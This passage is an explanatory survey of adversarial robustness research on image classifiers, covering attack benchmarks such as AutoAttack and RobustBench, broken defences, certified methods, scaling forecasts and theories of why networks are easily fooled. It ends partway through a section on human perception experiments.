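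They also listed warning signs. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a transfer attack. If either does worse, the gradient is probably misleading, and the measured robustness is too high.

Researchers who proposed defences then began to design attacks against their own work, but they were apparently poor judges of how to break it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Madry took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with such an "adaptive" evaluation, and got past all of them. No single method worked on every defence, so for each one they had to work out which component was blocking the attack and choose a loss that avoided it.

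### A common test

Expert evaluations were reliable but slow, and nobody could compare one team's attack with another's. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack as a fixed test with no settings for a defence's designers to choose. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

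Its four attacks fail in different circumstances. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

One of the PGD versions also uses a loss designed for networks with inflated scores. In its basic form, the attacker tries to raise

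(maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The value becomes positive when a wrong class takes the lead. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, as distillation at a high temperature roughly did, the ratio stays the same and the attacker still has a usable gradient.

RobustBench, which grew out of the AutoAttack leaderboard, added entry conditions. Croce and colleagues state that, in general, a model must have non-zero gradients and must not behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules exclude some defences that might be sound, but they make an automatic test more trustworthy. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still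 described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

An automatic test such as AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses in a defence. Three published defences on the CIFAR-10 list score below 0.3% under AutoAttack, but others did well under it and were broken later. One of these added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network and scored 71.28%. Adversarial examples built on the original network then transferred to the defence and reduced its robust accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. Checking for this kind of transfer was the second of the two tests that Carlini and Wagner had asked for in 2016.

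### The record year by year

The table lists the most robust leaderboard model published by the end of each year, measured by its lowest accuracy under any recorded attack. Clean accuracy is in brackets. The figures for early models reflect stronger attacks developed after the models were published.

| Year | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% (87.1%) | no entry |
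| 2019 | 59.5% (89.7%) | 29.2% (62.6%) |
| 2020 | 65.9% (91.1%) | 38.1% (68.5%) |
| 2021 | 66.6% (92.2%) | no improvement |
| 2022 | no improvement | 47.6% (73.8%) |
| 2023 | 71.1% (93.3%) | 59.7% (78.6%) |
| 2024 | 73.7% (93.7%) | no improvement |

*VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. Two results missing from the leaderboard are higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. It reported a gain of 3.9 points over the 2023 record, but the gain over the 2024 record is 1.3 points. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0%, more than eleven points above the leaderboard's best, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

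Every advance since 2018 has used adversarial training, and much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 has come from more training images. In 2020 Sven Gowal and colleagues trained a very large network on the standard 50,000 images and reached 57.1% accuracy under attack. A year later they added 100 million images from a generative model, and the same architecture reached 66.1%. A much smaller network trained on the generated images reached 58.5%, more than the large one had without them. The 2024 record used 300 million generated images.

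More classes make the problem harder. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, the top entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compared 186 robust models with networks trained in the usual way. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model scores 99.5%, so the robust models make about thirteen times as many errors. Part of that difference comes from architecture. For 41 CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary network of exactly the same design has a published score, and the robust models averaged 7.9 points lower. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points over 30 such models.

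Combining networks can reduce this loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. The loss has also shrunk over the years, and Wu and colleagues' transformer has higher clean and robust accuracy than every entry in the table.

### Two records that disappeared in 2024

*MeanSparse* (2024) proposed a small addition to networks that had already undergone adversarial training. It suppresses slight variations of the network's internal signals around their averages, on the theory that attackers exploit them. AutoAttack gave it new records on three datasets. An attack using BPDA, the 2018 technique for defences with useless gradients, then removed all three:

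| Dataset | Network before the addition | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In each case the final figure is slightly below the unmodified network's. *VanillaBench* still quotes the higher AutoAttack figures for these models, so its list of the most robust models is a little too favourable.

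*Ensemble everything everywhere*, which Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published in August 2024, reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and about 78% with a little of it. The classifier looked at several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, drew predictions from several of its layers, and combined them so as to limit the influence of any single prediction. Changes made to an image to fool the classifier also looked like the target class to people, which seemed to support the paper's claim that the classifier had learned something closer to human vision.

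That November Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr showed that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions had masked the gradient. This fault, which Athalye's study had examined six years earlier, had made the defence appear to set a world record. With standard adaptive techniques, they cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench's entry rules would have excluded the defence because it used random noise.

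### Guarantees

A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no permitted perturbation can change the model's answer for a given image. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with such a proof. This is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, whereas its accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

A program can get a proof by following ranges instead of single values. If ε is 8/255 and a pixel's value is 120, the network receives the range from 112 to 128. The program works out, layer by layer, the range that every later value could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the image is safe. The ranges usually grow quickly from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow, and this training lowers its accuracy.

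RobustBench lists a small network from Huan Zhang and colleagues that combines this method with tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But the guarantee comes with low accuracy on clean images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly. Bohang Zhang and colleagues later raised certified accuracy to about 40% with a different kind of network, still far below the roughly 74% that adversarial training achieves without a proof.

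Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the copies, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

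Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used this method in 2019 to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of ℓ2 size 0.5. Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022 by removing the noise with a generative model before classifying each copy. The best results in the table above are close to these figures, but they were measured against much larger changes. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 alters each value by about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual ImageNet attack is allowed to change every value by four steps, about twelve times as much.

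### A predicted plateau

If more data and larger networks have raised robust accuracy so far, enough of both might eventually close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by measuring how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using seven generators or generator settings of different quality.

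They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect training images, the main one is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays. It is the loss that no amount of scale can remove. In the full version, both B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and poorer images make both terms larger.

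According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computing used to train it, and network size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. Trained with the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million. A larger training run then produced the 73.71% record.

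Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect training images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The record model had needed a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the fitted curve to about a billion times the computation of the largest run. A better architecture or training method could also change the curve, and they see both as the way forward.

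### When people fail too

A limit below 100% might mean that the formula is wrong, or that some of the test images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, rating their confidence in each label as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

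The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points lower than on the clean ones. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted plateau. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the attacked images, so its overall score would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another kind. The rest no longer showed anything clear. The budget of 8/255 was supposed to be too small to change what an image shows, but it was large enough to do so in these images.

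The leaderboard's original test includes invalid images, so a model could get a perfect score only by giving answers that people would reject. Removing those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

But the invalid images explain only a minor part of the gap. People could still identify the object in the other 1,902 images, which make up 72% of the network's failures. The human estimate is also rough, because it is based on three people who knew the purpose of the study, and it counts thousands of images they never saw as correctly identified. In addition, no one searched for changes that would fool these particular people. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck.

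### What more scale has bought

Wang and colleagues instead trained at a much larger scale. Their largest network has a billion weights and learned from a dataset of more than a billion captioned web pictures. To reduce the computing needed, they did most of the training on small versions of the pictures, about 84 pixels across, with a two-step attack. A short final stage used larger pictures and a three-step attack. The run still took about twelve times as much computing as the previous best ImageNet model.

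They saw no sign of saturation. Their model was also more robust than earlier ones to attacks it had not been trained on. It was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each separate value, but it kept 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit of 2, about 14 points above the previous best model trained in the same way. The lack of saturation is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast, in which robust accuracy is still rising at today's scale and levels off only much later.

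Scale without adversarial training helps much less. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks covered pictures with coloured geometric patterns, pasted in objects, and added noise or changed the style, rather than using small perturbations. None of the attacks had access to the models' weights. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that an attack caused a model to misclassify.

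The average success rate followed the line

55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training images),

in percentage points. By this formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the rate only from about 36% to 23%. Ten times as many weights went with a drop of 13.4 points, against 3.2 for ten times as many images. Models with more data also tended to be larger, though, so these simple fits don't fully separate the two effects. Careful selection of training images seemed to matter as well. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

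Six people labelled pictures altered by one of the pattern attacks, choosing from only ten easily distinguished classes. They were right more than 93% of the time at every strength of the attack. Several of the models tested on the same ten classes lost accuracy sharply even at the weakest setting, but a network fine-tuned on similar patterns stayed much more accurate. Such fine-tuning also helped against patterns with new shapes, but not against patterns with new colours.

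These results are weak evidence about white-box robustness, because nobody fitted the attacks to the individual models. An ordinary ImageNet network with 76.5% clean accuracy still has zero robust accuracy on RobustBench.

### Do small budgets matter?

Some researchers think that defences are being tested against the wrong attacks. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues, among them Ian Goodfellow, argued that few real attackers have reason to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Zimmerli and colleagues make a similar point about content moderation, where a person uploading banned pictures can change them visibly as long as viewers still recognise what they show. A defence that works only against changes within 8/255 would not stop either kind of attack.

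The budget also only roughly matches human perception. The 727 invalid images from Bartoldson and colleagues all stayed within it. Bartoldson's team wants future attacks to be required to produce images that still fit their labels.

Defenders of the small budget mostly accept that it is artificial. RobustBench focuses on it because researchers have studied it most, and cites uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for the wider task of getting AI systems to see and act as people intend, and found that even the most robust of 18 networks remained far from human perception. Another argument for the small budget is that an attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a model that fails within the small budget will also fail against an attacker with the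 same access and more freedom.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a network that withstands changes within the budget may still fail on other changes. Croce and colleagues report that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. But adversarial training does help on average across a wider range of distortions.

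## Why the weakness persisted: explanations from 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training reduces the weakness without explaining it, and the linear explanation from 2014 proved incomplete. Later explanations lead to different predictions. Larger training runs should eventually fix the weakness if networks are too small or trained on too little data, but better ordinary training won't help if training for accuracy itself makes networks rely on fragile patterns.

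### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argued that a dataset can be large enough to teach accurate classification and still too small to teach robust classification. They proved this for an artificial problem with two classes. One class has a fixed pattern θ of d numbers, each about 1 in size, and the other has the opposite pattern, −θ. An image is its class's pattern plus random noise:

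x = yθ + σg,

where y is +1 or −1, g is standard normal noise, and σ is a small constant times the fourth root of d.

One labelled image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier uses that image as its weights, and most of the noise cancels when it adds up d products. Robustness takes more images because an attacker can exploit the errors in all the weights at once. If the classifier averages n images, each weight is off by about σ/√n. An ordinary image scores about d. An attacker who changes every value by ε can shift that score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This shift is roughly εdσ/√n as long as the errors are larger than the pattern. The attack therefore works until n reaches about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

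Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d. So for a fixed ε, the number of images needed grows roughly in proportion to √d. The value of √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10-sized image and 388 for an ImageNet-sized one.

Their experiments on real images were consistent with this argument. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified essentially all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90%, with little difference between training and test images. Much of the later improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from adding generated training images, which also fits the argument.

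However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes small perturbations, so it needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are black or white. In both problems, enough data removes the weakness, but the theorems concern artificial data, so they don't show how many photographs would be enough.

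### A conflict with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), by many of the same researchers, describes a problem that unlimited data can't solve. The label y is again +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d other features has an average of only ηy and a standard deviation of 1, so it barely helps predict the label by itself.

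If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the average of the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.06 turns an average of +0.03 into −0.03, and a classifier that relies on that average is then right about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because 0.06 is too small to change the sign of x₁.

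To do better than 95% on clean data, a classifier must sometimes predict against x₁ when the weak features indicate the other class. But an ordinary example with a wrong x₁ looks like an attacked example with a correct one. Any label the classifier assigns is wrong for one of the two, and examples with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

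Real networks show something similar. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted curves, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the perturbation an attacker needs.

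Photographs may not resemble the artificial problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argued that pictures from different classes in standard test sets almost never lie close enough together for small perturbations to confuse them. If so, one classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images, and the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to the task. Tsipras and colleagues cautioned against treating people as proof that such classifiers exist. They noted that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore.

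The leaderboard results support the critics, since the most robust CIFAR-10 models improved in both clean and robust accuracy between 2018 and 2024. A strict trade-off between the two may still exist near 100%, but these models had not reached that level.

### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, moved the idea of weak but useful features from artificial data to photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

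E[y·f(x)] > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image in the worst permitted way. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds, because both improve accuracy.

Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
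2. Perturb each training image slightly until this network assigns it to a chosen wrong class. A cat might become a "dog", for example.
3. Label the image with the wrong class. To a person, it is still an obvious cat with the label "dog".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on normal images with correct labels.

In the stricter version, every image in a class gets the same wrong label. A network that used what people see would learn to call cats "dog", and would get almost every normal test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of them correctly. When the wrong labels were random, the figure was 63.3%, and training on the original dataset gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, these figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

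The perturbation was the only useful link between the images and real dogs, so it must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of dogs, though people can't see them. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks can find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and those that learned more from the images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples built on the original network.

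They also ran the reverse experiment. They changed the pixels of an unrelated image until a *robust* network's internal signals matched those for a given training image. The resulting images mostly contained features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way, without attacks, had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that in the random version, a perturbation can also add a trace of a robust feature, such as a faint dog-like shape, and a new network might learn from that. The fixed relabelling largely rules this out, because the visible features of the original class point much more strongly to the wrong answer. Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network was copying the old one's decisions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that copying could improve accuracy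 on normal images only if the copied features were useful there, as they had claimed.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that useful features can't be the whole explanation. He built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others kept giving the correct answer. At 8/255, they fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

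| Perturbations in the training images | Correct on normal test images | Answers following the wrong-label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about normal images from his perturbations, so they exploited peculiarities of one network. He also trained a network on pictures that were all black or all white apart from slight noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values ranging from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network also fitted the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 per pixel then fooled it on almost every test image.

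Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said their claim was that fixing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The relabelling result has held up well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who had doubted it later replicated and extended it.

The meaning of the result is less settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to judging a feature's usefulness under only one kind of training and proposes testing whether the feature also helps under others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep them fully apart.

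The account by Ilyas and colleagues gives less reason than the others to expect that ordinary progress will help, because a more accurate network may just be better at using fragile features. They expect robustness to require training that deliberately builds in human preferences about which features count, and adversarial training does this crudely.

### Smooth fitting needs large networks

A network is easy to fool if its output changes steeply with its input. The Lipschitz constant L measures the steepest change, so moving the input a distance t changes the output by at most Lt. Suppose a score of +1 means "cat" and −1 means "dog". With L = 2, an attacker must move an image scored +1 by at least 0.5 to bring its score to zero. With L = 200, a move of 0.005 may be enough.

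Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small networks can't fit noisy data smoothly. For n training examples with d values each and a network with p adjustable weights, their bound is, apart from constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Solving n equations generally takes only about n unknowns. But with p = n, the bound on L is √d, or about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd weights, which is d times as many.

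The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a slowly changing function take almost the same value nearly everywhere. Such a function is unlikely to output +1 on many training examples and −1 on many others. The chance that a given function fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. If nd/L² is larger than p, probably none of them fits, and rearranging this gives the bound.

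The theorem applies only when the labels contain some unpredictable noise and the network fits the training labels closely enough to fit some of that noise. Nakkiran's black and white pictures show the mechanism on a small scale, since fitting the wrong labels forced the network to change its answer over tiny distances. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can avoid the problem.

They also estimated how many weights a network would need to be robust on real images, though they called this estimate highly speculative. Such images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so they replaced d with a smaller "effective" dimension. For MNIST, they estimated that a network would need 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights. In experiments by Madry's group, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated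 at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, while robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. On this view, ImageNet had no robust models simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a dimension roughly 100 times smaller than the pixel count, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. With ImageNet's 14 million images, a dimension of 40 would require only about 560 million weights, which some networks of the time already had. They caution that such estimates may not suit their theorem, because data packed into a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

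The bound also depends on how the data are assumed to be distributed. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to distributions with heavier tails. For these, the bound weakens to roughly n√d/p once the network is large compared with the number of examples, so a smooth fit might need only about n√d weights instead of nd. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 million weights instead of 154 million.

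In either form, the law gives only a minimum, so a large network can still be steep. Peter cites work on one family of models that is not robust at any size. Ordinary training has not made large image classifiers robust either. The law therefore predicts that size will help when the training also rewards robustness, which matches the results of adversarial training.

### High dimensions and the set of images called "cat"

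Older arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable also involve high dimension. Suppose images were distributed like normal noise in 3,072 dimensions, scaled so that a typical image has length 1, and a classifier were wrong on 1% of them. The geometry of such a space guarantees that at least half of all images lie within 0.042 of an image the classifier gets wrong, and at least 99% within 0.084. In a 2018 experiment, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but still got other points on the spheres wrong.

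Real images are less spread out than noise, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that the inevitability argument fails if images of at least one class concentrate in a small part of the space. For a robust classifier to exist, the classes must also lie far enough apart. Checking both conditions for natural photographs is generally intractable.

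In March 2026 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli shifted the focus from the images to the network. They studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they called its perceptual manifold. They hypothesized that this set extends in so many directions that it passes close to every image. If so, an attacker can turn a picture of a truck into a "cat" with a small change because the network's cat set is always nearby.

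To sample the set, a program draws each of the 3,072 values uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the values along the gradient to raise the probability of "cat", keeping them within that range, and stops when the probability passes a threshold (80% in the ImageNet experiments). The researchers repeated this up to a million times per class.

They measured dimension in two ways. The participation ratio is

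PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions those distances are nearly equal. This measure reflects local structure, and gave only lower bounds for the networks because even a million samples are sparse in so large a space.

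For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a single class, the two measures gave about 10 and 24. On ImageNet, the ratio was at least 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images. Nearly all the sampled "cat" images looked like noise.

The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them for that. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from three of the lowest-dimensional sets, with ratios of 80 to 140, looked recognisably like a deer, a dog and a horse. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same relationship.

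### What the distance formula shows

To explain why dimension should matter, Salvatore and colleagues model the cat set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. They estimate its expected squared distance from a random image as

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. A random value between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, and so does the corresponding value of the ellipsoid's randomly placed centre. Their difference has variance 1/6, and there are D − d such directions.

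With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. With d = 3,060, it is 12/6, or 2. This term alone suggests that the squared distance almost vanishes as d rises toward D.

The second term can cancel most of that reduction. At d = 3,060, √(d/6) is about 22.6, so the term disappears only if R is at least that large. Pixel values span a range of only 1, so an ellipsoid of this dimension that fits entirely within the permitted range can have an R of at most about 0.5. The second term would then be at least 487, and the total would fall only from 509 to about 490. If the ellipsoid may extend beyond the permitted range and has the same overall variance as uniform noise, R is 16 and the total is about 45.

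A set must therefore be wide as well as high-dimensional to come close to every image. The measured distances show that the networks' sets come close. The squared distance from random noise was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. But the formula doesn't show that the sets come close because of their number of dimensions.

### Are the two dimensions comparable?

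The human side of the comparison is weak because Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to represent what people would accept as a cat, and people accept much more. People still see a cat when every pixel of a cat photograph has faint independent noise, so strictly speaking the human set also extends in all 3,072 directions. The network's cat set also contains most natural cat photographs, and measuring only those would again give a dimension of about 10.

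Faint noise can greatly raise the nearest-neighbour estimate, which depends on the smallest distances between samples, but it barely changes the participation ratio. If natural images start at a ratio of 10, adding noise with 2% of their total variance raises it only to about 10.4. Noise with as much total variance as the images would raise it to about 40.

A reviewer made the same objection in a critical blog post about the paper and tested it. The reviewer added noise in ways that left the object recognisable, such as surrounding it with strong noise, and both measures then gave roughly 250 dimensions for the human set. That is still far below 3,060, but it matches the participation ratio of the most robust networks. The tests were informal, and the reviewer did not ask a panel of people to label the images.

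The starting point matters even more. Uniform noise already varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a non-robust network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, the sampled "cats" are nearly identical to the starting noise and have nearly the same dimension. The reviewer started from images of a single colour instead, and got about 3 on the participation ratio and about 13 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The reviewer did not consider these figures correct either, but used them to show how much the method depends on its starting images.

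Earlier work suggests that the high dimension isn't only a product of the noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training photographs of other classes, changed them only within a randomly chosen flat slice of the image space, and looked for images that the network confidently classified as "cat". Two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, which here is 3,072. So if slices with 50 dimensions usually contain a "cat", the set of "cat" images must behave like a space with about 3,022. The estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, and the choice of starting images made no difference.

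But this measure also depends on distance, because a set looks wider from a nearby starting point. Both methods therefore partly measure how close the network's cat set lies to other images, which is what the hypothesis is meant to explain. Neither measures the set's volume. As the blog review points out, a web of thin tubes could pass near every image and still fill almost none of the space.

The two studies also disagree about how robustness relates to dimension. Fort and colleagues reported that networks more robust to corrupted images had higher-dimensional sets, while Salvatore and colleagues found that networks more robust to attacks had lower-dimensional ones. The results may differ because the studies looked at different kinds of robustness or because they measured dimension differently.

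Salvatore and colleagues predict that no network will become robust until the dimension of its sets approaches that of human concepts. The results from the 18 networks only partly support this. One has a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios range from about 1,400 to 3,000, so a network can gain a good deal of robustness while its sets stay very high-dimensional. Adversarial training could also be causing both the gain in robustness and the drop in dimension. A more direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing them attacks, and then measure their robust accuracy.

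## 2018 to 2026: showing people the images that fool machines

Before 2018, hardly anyone had tested in a controlled experiment whether adversarial examples leave people's judgements unchanged. Later experiments found that these images influence people too, though usually far less than they influence networks. The comparison is uneven because an attacker can follow a network's gradient, and nobody can do that with a brain. Attacks on people are therefore all transfer attacks, which are a weaker test than the white-box attacks possible on networks.

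### Images flashed for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to maximise the chance that images built to fool networks would also fool people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because images that fool many networks tend to fool new ones. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail that people can't see. They allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and people could notice the changes.

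Thirty-eight people chose between two labels, such as cat or dog. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. People make mistakes at that speed even on clean pictures, so a small effect of the perturbation can show up in the error rate.

Any added noise might raise the error rate by spoiling the picture, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also did worse with the upright perturbation. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with it than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average increase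 in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same sessions.

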